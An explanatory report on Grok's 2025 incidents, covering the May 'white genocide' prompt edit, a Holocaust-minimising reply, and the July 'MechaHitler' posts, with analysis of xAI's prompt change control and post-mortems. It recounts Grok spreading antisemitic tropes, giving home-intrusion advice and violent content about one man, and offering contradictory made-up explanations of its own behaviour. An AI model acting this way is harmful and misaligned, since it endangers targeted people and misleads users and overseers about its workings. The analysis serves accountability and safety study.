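# Grok's 2025 behavioral incidents as evidence about xAI's safety practice

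## What is Grok, and what controls what it says?

Grok is both a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them, made by the American company xAI. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it launched Grok that November. People use Grok through a website, phone apps, a programming interface, and the social network X (formerly Twitter), where users can tag the account @grok in a post to get a public answer. That account, the reply bot, brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025 and posted antisemitic messages in July 2025.

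Musk controls both X and xAI. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, and that he is directly involved in developing it. In June 2025 he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk was still using his slogan for Grok, "maximally truth-seeking", when Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026.

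The company has changed owners and names since the incidents. According to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), xAI bought X in 2025, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the combined business went public that June. On 6 July 2026 xAI became SpaceXAI. Three months later, after President Trump called for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). The Russian report *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026) says the official X account soon carried the new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. "xAI" here means the company under any of these names. The purchase of X matters more than the name changes because the same company makes the model, runs the network where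 it posts, and holds many of the posts it learns from.

### The layers behind an answer

Much of what outsiders know about how xAI builds Grok comes from the company's model cards. A model card, also called a system card, is a developer's published report on a model's testing and safeguards. Fortune (2025) treated publishing one as an industry standard. xAI's cards refer to its safety framework, the company's published policy on severe AI risks.

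A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates which token is likely to follow everything before it. The calculation uses the model's weights, billions of numbers set during pretraining and later training. An answer therefore depends on the weights and on the text the model is given, which consists of the system prompt, the retrieved pages and the user's message. Filters are separate from the model.

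In pretraining, xAI has the model predict the next token in a large body of text. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including scientific writing, legal documents, source code and X posts. The company may also train on users' conversations with Grok, unless they opt out. It is less clear what the 2025 models were trained on. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* (December 2025) gave xAI no points for disclosing which user data went into training, though Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from X posts. xAI filters its data, but a model that predicts X posts well has to be able to predict some offensive ones. After pretraining, the model can write in a wide range of voices, and later training has to narrow that range.

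xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sets out how the company does this for a recent model. After some extra training on chosen subjects comes supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, including examples that reason through xAI's policy on which requests to refuse. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. A second language model looks for bad conduct such as deception and lowers the score when it finds any. All of this ends up in the weights, so users see the effect only when xAI puts a new version of the model into service.

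The system prompt is plain text that the developer places before the user's message to steer the answer. xAI keeps separate prompts for the chat assistant and the reply bot, and SpaceXAI has a public collection of both on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced some lines that xAI identified in the reply bot's prompt in July 2025. They included instructions to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

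The model follows such sentences because later training rewarded it for following instructions. How closely it follows them varies from model to model, and the training applies to bad instructions as well as good ones. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the prompt contained the refusal policy, so part of the model's safety depended on text that could be edited. Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely. xAI says that, as a side effect, it went along with system prompts that encouraged misuse in 32% of tests, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

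Retrieval adds text that nobody at xAI wrote. Grok 4 composes its own search queries and pulls in live web pages and X posts, according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. xAI trained Grok 4, unlike Grok 3, to use such tools, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what the company or Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that. Musk's opinions can therefore end up in an answer even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

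The user's message comes next, along with the surrounding conversation when Grok is used on X. The only remaining controls are filters. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes input filters that screen requests for abuse, and the filter described in the Grok 4.20 card targets restricted chemical and biological knowledge. There is less evidence for an output filter. The Grok 4.20 card mentions real-time safety monitoring only as something to explore. Czopek records that on 8 July 2025 the @grok account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", but the model may have written that post itself, and chatbots are unreliable sources on how their own systems work.

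### One tagged post

People on X usually tag Grok in discussions already under way. For example, a post claims a city has banned gas stoves, people argue underneath, and somebody replies "@grok is this true?" Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the bot's first months on X, and found that about 80% of requests were replies inside an existing thread. The median request came about five hours after the thread began.

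X's software registers the tag, but Grok does not always reply. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, found that about 62% of requests got a reply between August and November 2025. To produce a reply, a program assembles a single long text. Roughly, the reply bot's system prompt goes at the top, and the gas-stove post, the surrounding conversation and the question go below it. An input filter can stop the request at this stage.

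The text then goes to whichever Grok model xAI has connected to the bot. That model's pretraining and later training finished long before, and they affect the reply only through its weights. The bot on X does not always use the newest model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes plans to add that model to X "at a later date". If the model can search, it may write a query about the city and gas stoves, and the program adds the results to the text. The model then writes its reply token by token, often in under 450 characters. Any filter on the output would have to act at this point, because the reply is published next under the @grok name.

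Bobek and colleagues report a median of 2.68 minutes between a request and Grok's public reply. Mei and colleagues' hourly average equals about 314,000 replies a day. Staff could not read replies at that speed and volume before they appear, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

### Why an edit to the prompt works at once

The program adds the system prompt to every request because the model does not retain it from one request to the next. An engineer with the right password can edit the stored prompt, and the new text applies to every request that arrives after the servers load it, normally within minutes. The edit does not change the weights. Changing those takes more work, because engineers have to prepare data, run the training, test the result and install it. xAI trained Grok 4 on a supercomputer with 200,000 graphics processors.

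Editing the prompt is therefore the natural quick fix. When Grok 4 was found to be looking up Musk's views, xAI edited the prompts, and Willison pointed out a new line telling the model to base its responses on independent analysis. An edit can also quickly cause problems, because it reaches all users at once and, as Mahadevan told Czopek, "A single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people."

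Software teams had this problem with live systems long before chatbots, and they handle it with change control, the reviews, permissions and tests that a change must pass before it reaches users. Typically a second engineer must approve the edit, only a few accounts can publish it, and automated tests run before release. The new version may go to a small share of users before the rest. A log records who changed what, so the team can restore the old version in one step. If a change still causes damage, the team writes a post-mortem, which explains what caused the failure and what the team will do differently.

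Prompts arguably need testing more than ordinary code does. A competent programmer can usually trace what a line of code will do, but nobody can tell from reading "keep it engaging" how that instruction will affect a model with billions of weights across 300,000 replies a day. The only way to find out is to run the model on realistic threads. Published safety results also depend on the prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests run with the production system prompt, which is the sensible choice, but the scores apply only to that prompt. A later edit could change them, and the company would have to repeat the tests to know.

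xAI had a warning about this before either incident. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, defended the company by explaining that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", in words that Willison preserves. He offered this as an excuse, but it describes missing change control rather exactly. In May 2025 the company promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".

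Users caught the February change because they could read the prompt. Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it asks of Grok. Publishing them on GitHub serves the same purpose less directly. As Willison pointed out, staff updated the public copy by hand in 2025, so it could differ from the prompt Grok was using.

### A chatbot that answers in public

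Grok's reply bot publishes its answers under an official account on its owner's network, whereas most chatbots show a bad answer only to one person. Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. That week was unusual because a marketing video with 78 million views had just gone out. Their hourly average for the whole period implies about 3.9 million posts a week. Even so, a fault that affected one reply in a thousand would put about 300 bad posts a day in public view.

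Few people see a typical Grok reply. Half of those that Mei and colleagues checked had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44. The danger comes from the exceptions that reach many more people. Anyone can quote or screenshot a reply immediately, and Mei and colleagues saw users quoting Grok's earlier posts to win arguments. Screenshots also remain after a reply is deleted, so Czopek could document the July 2025 posts after the originals were gone.

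Grok is also used in more hostile settings than a private assistant. Mei and colleagues used a language model to sort 41,735 interactions and classed about 43% as ones in which Grok served as a user's advocate, a user's adversary or a judge of disputed facts. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from March to October 2025. They go further, arguing that users mainly bring Grok into polarized debates as an arbiter rather than use it as a general assistant. The other two studies found that plain requests for information were the largest category. Much of this difference probably comes from method, since Migliarini and colleagues grouped whole threads by subject while the others labeled single requests, and a simple factual question can be part of a hostile argument. Open harassment is rare among requests, at 0.4% according to Bobek and colleagues.

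A rare request can still do harm when the surrounding thread becomes part of the model's input. Migliarini and colleagues found that users got past Grok's safety training by giving it a persona or setting a tone for it to copy, without using technical tricks. In the July 2025 post-mortem that Willison reproduced, xAI similarly blamed lines in its own prompt, such as the one about matching a post's tone, for making the bot reinforce leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech.

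Public posts, including Grok's own notorious replies, can also become sources for its later answers, because Grok searches X and the web and its training data include X posts. Within days of the July incident, xAI described a case in which Grok 4 was asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about it having called itself "MechaHitler".

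## What happened in May 2025, when Grok kept raising "white genocide"?

The February 2025 edit, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, came in Grok 3's first week. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok 3 listed Trump first. xAI stopped that by adding a line to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok 3 had also been naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. The February edit addressed this with another line in the system prompt, which users found on 23 February.

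They found the instruction because Grok repeated it in the reasoning it writes before answering, which one of its settings displays. The instruction didn't work very well. In the exchange described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the edit. Nolan (2025) collects his posts in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He wrote that the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". He added that "the system is working as it should".

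That last claim is hard to accept. Readable prompts helped users catch the line, but only after release, so Babuschkin was in effect counting the public as xAI's quality check. The Decoder also reports a slightly different version of events, in which the review process missed the line before a larger update went out. It is unclear from Babuschkin's posts whether nobody reviewed the edit, in which case xAI needed to make review compulsory, or reviewers overlooked the line, in which case it needed better reviewers or better tests.

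Removing the line did not bring the old answers back permanently. By 13 April, when The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that it was hard to tell. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. If so, further training or some adjustment to the output could be the cause. One reporter's tests can't rule out a more ordinary cause, such as different search results, but two models gave the same new answer even when the reporter rephrased the question, which looks deliberate. When someone called for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

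### The edit of 14 May

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people. In its South African version, the alleged victims are mainly farmers. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) points out that South African police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups and are usually motivated by theft. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted the theory for months. It was in the news that week because the Trump administration had just admitted several dozen white South Africans as refugees.

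On 13 May Musk shared a video of white crosses lining a South African road, each supposedly representing a murdered white farmer, and commented "So many crosses". When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorate murdered farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*.

According to xAI, someone changed the reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time the next day. Grok then began to bring up South Africa in its answers on other subjects. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered (twice since 2020) and then turned to "white genocide", summarizing the claims about farm attacks and the contrary view of courts and experts before concluding, "I remain skeptical of both narratives". Another user asked Grok to discuss someone's account in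 the style of a pirate. CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot brought up ‘white genocide’ in unrelated queries* quotes the reply, which began "Argh, matey", stayed on topic for about a sentence, and then called white genocide "a stormy claim", still in pirate dialect. DiResta (2025), in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, recalls that a video of a kitten playing with water in a sink also prompted a lecture on South Africa.

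CNN found that many other replies that afternoon were normal. The replies that reporters preserved tend not to endorse the theory outright. They present a debunked claim as an open dispute, which is bad but probably not what the person behind the edit wanted.

A prompt edit explains this pattern well, because the prompt would have included a line about South Africa even when the question was about HBO. If the line wasn't explicitly limited to questions about South Africa, the model might answer the question and then follow that instruction as well. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made a similar inference before xAI had explained anything. He argued in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that a more careful change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make.

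Independent researchers produced similar replies by placing a short instruction before their questions, according to The Conversation's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*. The instruction was to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. A sentence or two of that kind is therefore enough to cause the behavior, though the experiment doesn't show what wording Grok actually received.

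Experts offered other explanations that week. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that badly done finetuning could have made the model apply a new pattern everywhere. David Harris of UC Berkeley raised the possibility of data poisoning with CNN, in which outsiders might have flooded the system with posts to change its behavior. Neither explanation fits as easily as a prompt edit with behavior that appeared and vanished within a day. Riedl also concluded that, if a prompt edit was the cause, xAI had released it without enough testing. A trial on a few dozen ordinary threads would very likely have exposed the fault.

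### The correction and xAI's statement

It isn't clear how long the edited prompt was in use. xAI said the edit was made at 6:15 AM New York time. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025) reports that users noticed the replies on Wednesday afternoon, and CNN found that many had been deleted by late afternoon. If xAI's time is right, the edit was probably live for longer than the few hours in which people were watching Grok give these replies.

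The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, with documenting the behavior first. CNBC then reproduced it from several accounts, although one of its test questions already contained the words "white genocide," so it was a weak test of whether Grok would raise the subject unprompted. By Thursday, Grok was calling the idea "widely debunked" when Nolan and Smith asked about it.

xAI left reporters' questions unanswered for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on Thursday, 15 May, it posted an explanation on X, most of which IT-Online reproduces. An unauthorized modification to the reply bot's prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", and the person or people responsible had got around the company's existing code review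 for prompt changes. xAI had investigated and reversed the edit, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and it promised to publish its prompts, tighten review and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

xAI's explanation is a real but limited admission. The company identified the part of the system at fault, said when the problem occurred and conceded that its own procedure had failed, when it could have called the episode a glitch or blamed users.

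### The Holocaust reply of 15 May

On Thursday, after the South Africa replies had died down, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis killed. Grok answered about six million, citing "mainstream sources", but added that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes the reply at length.

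The primary evidence for the number of Holocaust victims is extensive. SAN's *Musk's Grok caps off a tumultuous May* (2025) lists sources including demographic studies from before and after the war and documents produced by Jews and resistance groups. The Independent (2025) noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimization of the number of victims. Grok's reply did not propose a lower number, but it cast doubt on the accepted one without grounds.

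On Friday Grok told a user that the edit of 14 May had caused its Holocaust comment and that xAI had corrected the problem by 15 May. It is less clear whether xAI itself ever said this. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), written after Grok's antisemitic posts that July, says that xAI issued a statement blaming the comment on an "unauthorized modification". But The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the edit and the comment were connected. xAI's statement of 15 May refers only to "a political topic", and the explanations that Mediaite and others quote came from Grok. The lawmakers probably either applied xAI's statement to both episodes or mistook a post by @grok for one by xAI.

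The Decoder suggested the Holocaust reply may have been a side effect of the edit, since the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general. This is plausible, but the account of the prompt comes from Grok itself. The timing also fits poorly, because the South Africa replies had mostly stopped on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. The explanation would still fit if xAI removed the edit in stages or later than it seemed to. xAI did not say when it removed the edit.

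Another possible cause of the Holocaust reply is the reply bot's regular prompt. TechYes reproduces the sentences "You are extremely skeptical" and "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" from the version xAI published. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that a prompt update from around May warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. The reply reads very much as if Grok applied those sentences to a subject where they do harm. This explanation is less comfortable for xAI, because it would mean that text the company had approved caused the reply, without any rogue edit.

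However, The Decoder found on 21 May that Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, apparently with the skeptical sentences still in place, so those sentences can't have produced the bad answer every time. But a language model can give different answers to the same question under the same prompt, so a single reply on Thursday and a few better ones the following week are weak evidence. Someone would have to ask the question many times under each version of the prompt and compare the results, and only xAI has the edited version.

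### What xAI left out

xAI did not disclose who made the edit, as Neowin (2025) noted when the statement came out. The central sentence in the statement is that "an unauthorized modification was made", which has no actor in it. Gizmodo suspected that this was deliberate. The promised remedy does refer to "xAI employees", so an insider is the natural reading, but the company didn't spell that out or say whether one person acted alone. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Conversation reports that xAI blamed a "rogue employee". That phrase occurs in one of Grok's posts, which Futurism quotes, and not in the company's statement.

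xAI also did not publish the exact wording of the edit. The wording matters because an instruction to "accept" a theory is propaganda, while an instruction to "discuss both sides" could be a clumsy attempt at balance, and Grok's hedged replies are consistent with either. Nothing technical prevented xAI from including the line, since it was already publishing the rest of the prompt.

The biggest unknown is how the edit got past review. Someone may have had a password that allowed direct changes to the live prompt, used a route meant for emergencies, or approved their own work. A colleague may also have approved the edit without reading it. "Circumvented" could describe almost any of these, and each would need a different fix.

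Many people attributed the edit to Musk. Gizmodo made the case most directly, arguing that he cared about the subject, that Grok had contradicted him on it the day before, and that he has a history of changing his products when they displease him. It also conceded that there was no proof, and that employees might have wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favor without being asked. Musk was in the Middle East with Trump, where it was early afternoon at the time of the edit, so he would have been awake, but that is little evidence that he was involved. DiResta observed that he had not acknowledged the episode in his own posts.

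### Why Grok's own account is weak evidence

Reporters and users naturally asked the chatbot what had happened. Its answers included the following:

- In a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., it volunteered that "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", as Thompson (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*, reports.
- It told another user that nobody had instructed it to accept the claim, and then, in the same thread, that the instruction had come from "specific user-provided facts". CNN saw both posts before they disappeared.
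- It told CNN that it had failed to "pivot away from the incorrect topic" after raising it.
- It blamed a finetuning update that gave too much weight to the topic, in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025).

These explanations can't all be true, and the one about finetuning contradicts xAI's own. Grok has no access to the company's edit logs and no memory of how it produced earlier replies. When someone asks it for a cause, it writes a plausible one from whatever text is available, and on 14 May that text included other people's theories. In its replies to CNBC, Grok cited X users' posts and news reports about its own behavior before suggesting that somebody had deliberately adjusted its programming.

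However, a model can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, as Grok did with the February line. The Kennedy reply is therefore better evidence than the later explanations, since Grok seems to have written it while the edit was in effect and nobody had asked about its instructions. But a model can also paraphrase a prompt badly or invent one. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci obtained what looked like the text of the edit from Grok, and Platformer warned readers not to trust that text.

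### A rogue employee, or a company without a working check?

The charitable reading of the incident is that one employee broke the rules. The critical reading is that one person at xAI could change what a public product told its users, and nothing stopped it. Both can be true, though people tend to argue as if they had to choose. Blaming a rogue employee identifies who made the edit but doesn't explain why one person's edit was enough to reach the public.

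xAI's statement supports the critical reading even if the charitable one is correct and a single employee acted alone and against policy. By xAI's own account, it had a review process and this employee got around it. No second engineer had to approve the new text before it went live, and no automatic test blocked it, although the fault showed up in replies about baseball and kittens. Outsiders were publicizing the replies before xAI commented. If the employee was senior, or was acting for someone senior, the problem is worse, because then the review process doesn't bind the people most likely to want a political edit.

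xAI does have a reasonable defense here. Software companies commonly give some engineers emergency access to live systems, because a broken product can't always wait for a second signature, and any such access can be abused. One bypass, taken alone, would not prove that a company is careless. But emergency access normally comes with an alert to other staff and a prompt review afterwards, and xAI didn't claim that either had worked.

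This was also the second time someone had changed a prompt without approval on a subject that touched Musk's political interests, and it came eighty days after users found the February line. xAI may have introduced its review process in between, which would be an improvement, but if so, the process failed within three months. DiResta argued that companies should publish their prompts with a version history and keep audit trails. A change log would resolve most of the open questions about 14 May. xAI presumably has those answers already, since it said that it had completed "a thorough investigation".

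## What happened in July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler"?

Musk next criticized Grok publicly about a month after the Holocaust reply, when it told an X user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. According to Saeedy's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (2025), Musk replied on 17 June that this was "objectively false" and added, "Grok is parroting legacy media. Working on it." But Grok's answer was correct, and the pattern goes back to at least 2001, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

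Musk then vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors. On 21 June, he asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts. On 4 July, he announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly", and said users should notice a difference. He didn't tell them what xAI had changed.

### The instructions xAI published on 6 July

On Sunday, 6 July, xAI made one part of the change public by uploading a rewritten system prompt to GitHub. In two new lines, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated". xAI wrote and published both lines deliberately. The Verge covered them the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*.

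The May prompt had told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A model following that instruction could still find a newspaper article convincing, but one that assumes media bias discounts the article before evaluating it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI's capabilities and dangers, considered the new wording more aggressive than the old.

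In a less noticed part of the rewrite, xAI removed lines advising caution about X posts and web search results, according to an X user quoted in thezvi's long blog post on the episode, *No, Grok, No*. If that is right, the new prompt made Grok less likely to rely on journalists and more likely to rely on anonymous posts, which seems unwise on a network with so many trolls.

The main safeguard in the new prompt lines was the phrase "well substantiated", but it was weak because the model itself judged what counted as substantiated. In one thread from those days, a user wrote that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know". When someone asked what there was to know, Grok listed propaganda, "anti-white stereotypes" and forced diversity. Asked whether this was true, it used the prompt's word to lend authority to its claims, replying, "Yes, it's substantiated by extensive critiques".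 When another user asked whether a particular group was behind it all, Grok repeated an old conspiracy theory, naming Jewish studio executives and offering theories about their motives.

The press had reported that exchange, or one very like it, by 7 July. *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists coverage from that day of Grok's remarks about Jewish executives. Grok was therefore giving antisemitic answers before the late-night code change that xAI later blamed.

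Grok's politics had shifted on only some subjects. It told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. During the same few days, it blamed Musk and Trump for deadly floods in Texas.

The *New York Times* tested the shift more systematically, and The Decoder summarizes the results in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When the newspaper repeated the question about political violence after the July rewrite, Grok claimed that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents", which was much closer to what Musk wanted to hear. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, especially those about government and the economy, though they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

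### The posts of 8 July

According to xAI, the code change went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, 7 July. The posts that made the incident famous came the next day.

The best-documented thread began with a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called the children who died in flooding at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok claimed to recognize the account's owner in a screenshot of a woman, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The woman seems to have no connection with the account, and NPR found what appears to be the video in the screenshot posted on TikTok as early as 2021.

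Neo-Nazis have used the phrase "every damn time" to harass Jewish people online, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. When users asked Grok what it meant by the phrase, it called it "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme", in a reply that CBS News quotes, and claimed that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism".

Far-right users quickly noticed. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted, "Incredible things are happening." Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Another user asked why Hitler would be effective. Czopek quotes Grok's reply, which described rounding people up, taking away their rights and using camps, and recommended this because it was "total".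 Neo-Nazi accounts then coaxed Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later described this as "pure satire". In at least one exchange, a user had apparently asked it to choose between that name and an antisemitic one. The blogger thezvi therefore considers it a stretch, "but only a bit", to say Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Grok could have refused both names, but it enthusiastically adopted the one it chose.

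Some of the worst posts targeted one person, Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer who often argues about politics on X. When users asked how to break into his home, Grok suggested equipment and used the times of his posts to estimate when he would be asleep. It also wrote graphic passages about raping him. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts. These may have been the most dangerous replies of the day, since they gave strangers practical advice for attacking him.

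The best-known figure comes from a letter to Musk dated 21 July, in which lawmakers wrote that in one hour Grok had repeated more than 100 times a trope neo-Nazis use to dehumanize Jews (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They didn't name the trope or give a source for the count, but they probably meant "every damn time". Mei and colleagues' figures for that autumn work out to about 13,000 replies an hour. If the July rate was similar, a hundred replies would be less than 1% of the total, and most people who tagged Grok that day would have seen nothing unusual. Still, a hundred uses of one trope in an hour can't be a single fluke, and the count leaves out antisemitic replies that used other words.

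Much of the record consists of screenshots, because xAI deleted many of the posts. A screenshot rarely shows the whole thread, and thezvi warns that users could include invisible instructions in their messages to Grok. Some replies may therefore have taken more prompting than the screenshots show. People also shared the most shocking examples they could find, which makes it hard to judge how often Grok behaved this way, but xAI never disputed that the posts were real.

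### Sixteen hours

Czopek gives the times of Grok's retractions in Eastern time. xAI used Pacific time in its later statement, a thread on X that the Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces. In Pacific time, the sequence was roughly as follows:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 11 PM | The code change goes live |
| 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice bad replies and start investigating |
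| 8 July, about 3 PM | Grok calls its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" and condemns Nazism |
| 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the reply bot |
| 8 July, about 4 PM | The @grok account announces that it is removing "inappropriate posts" |
| 8 July, night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from its published prompt |

To outside observers, the shutdown looked more gradual. NPR saw Grok stop writing text during the afternoon and reply only with images for a while, until the images stopped too.

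If staff noticed the replies before noon, as "morning" implies, they left the bot running for at least three more hours. xAI said it began investigating immediately, and finding the cause may well have taken that long, but it could have switched the bot off without knowing the cause. When xAI switched the bot off, it gave "increased abusive usage" as the reason.

A member of staff, rather than the model, probably wrote the announcement that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", because it appeared roughly 45 minutes after xAI says it disabled the bot. It is less clear who wrote Grok's retraction at about 3 PM. Its explanation, "an earlier model iteration", contradicts the one xAI gave later.

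### xAI's account of 12 July

Musk commented first, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that xAI was addressing this. That evening he presented Grok 4, a release planned before the incident, and said nothing directly about the posts.

xAI posted its post-mortem on the @grok account on the night of 11 to 12 July. It opened with an apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) calls rare, for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". xAI then gave a much more detailed explanation than it had in May.

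xAI said the fault began in "an upstream code path", meaning software that prepares a request before the language model receives it. The company stressed that this was independent of the model itself. An update triggered deprecated code, which engineers had marked for retirement but not yet removed. That code added old instructions to what the model read with each request. The instructions made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and it started to echo the threads it was answering.

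To find the harmful lines, xAI ran what it calls ablations, in which engineers remove an instruction and run the system again to see whether the bad behavior goes away. xAI blamed three of the eleven instructions in the restored set.

One line of Grok's instructions described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A model asked a leading question about Jewish surnames would normally object to the premise or decline to answer. This line makes both responses look like the timidity the model is supposed to avoid. Unlike the 6 July prompt, it also does not require claims to be well substantiated.

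Another line read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." This is harmless in an argument about gas stoves, where Grok would match the casual style of the posts above its reply. Under a neo-Nazi's post, Grok would have to sound like a neo-Nazi, and a language model can't easily copy the style without the content because it learned both from the same texts. xAI said the line led Grok to put earlier posts in the thread ahead of "responding responsibly or refusing to respond".

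The last line that xAI blamed told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and not to repeat what the original post already contained. Refusals and standard paragraphs about hate speech are not engaging. The ban on repetition also pushes the model to add something new, and in a hateful thread the easiest addition is a more extreme version of what is already there. xAI concluded that the bot had at times ignored its "core values" to engage the user.

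The three lines would also have reinforced one another as a thread went on. Once Grok posted a slur, that reply became part of the conversation it had to match the next time someone tagged it. As thezvi explains, when a model's context shows it producing such text, it predicts what the author of such text would write next.

The other eight instructions were mostly mundane, such as replying in the language of the post, but two deserve mention. One described Grok as a "maximally based" AI, "based" being online slang for unapologetically opinionated. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) preserves a post from 8 July in which Grok joked that if Musk wiped its mind that night, "at least I'll die based".

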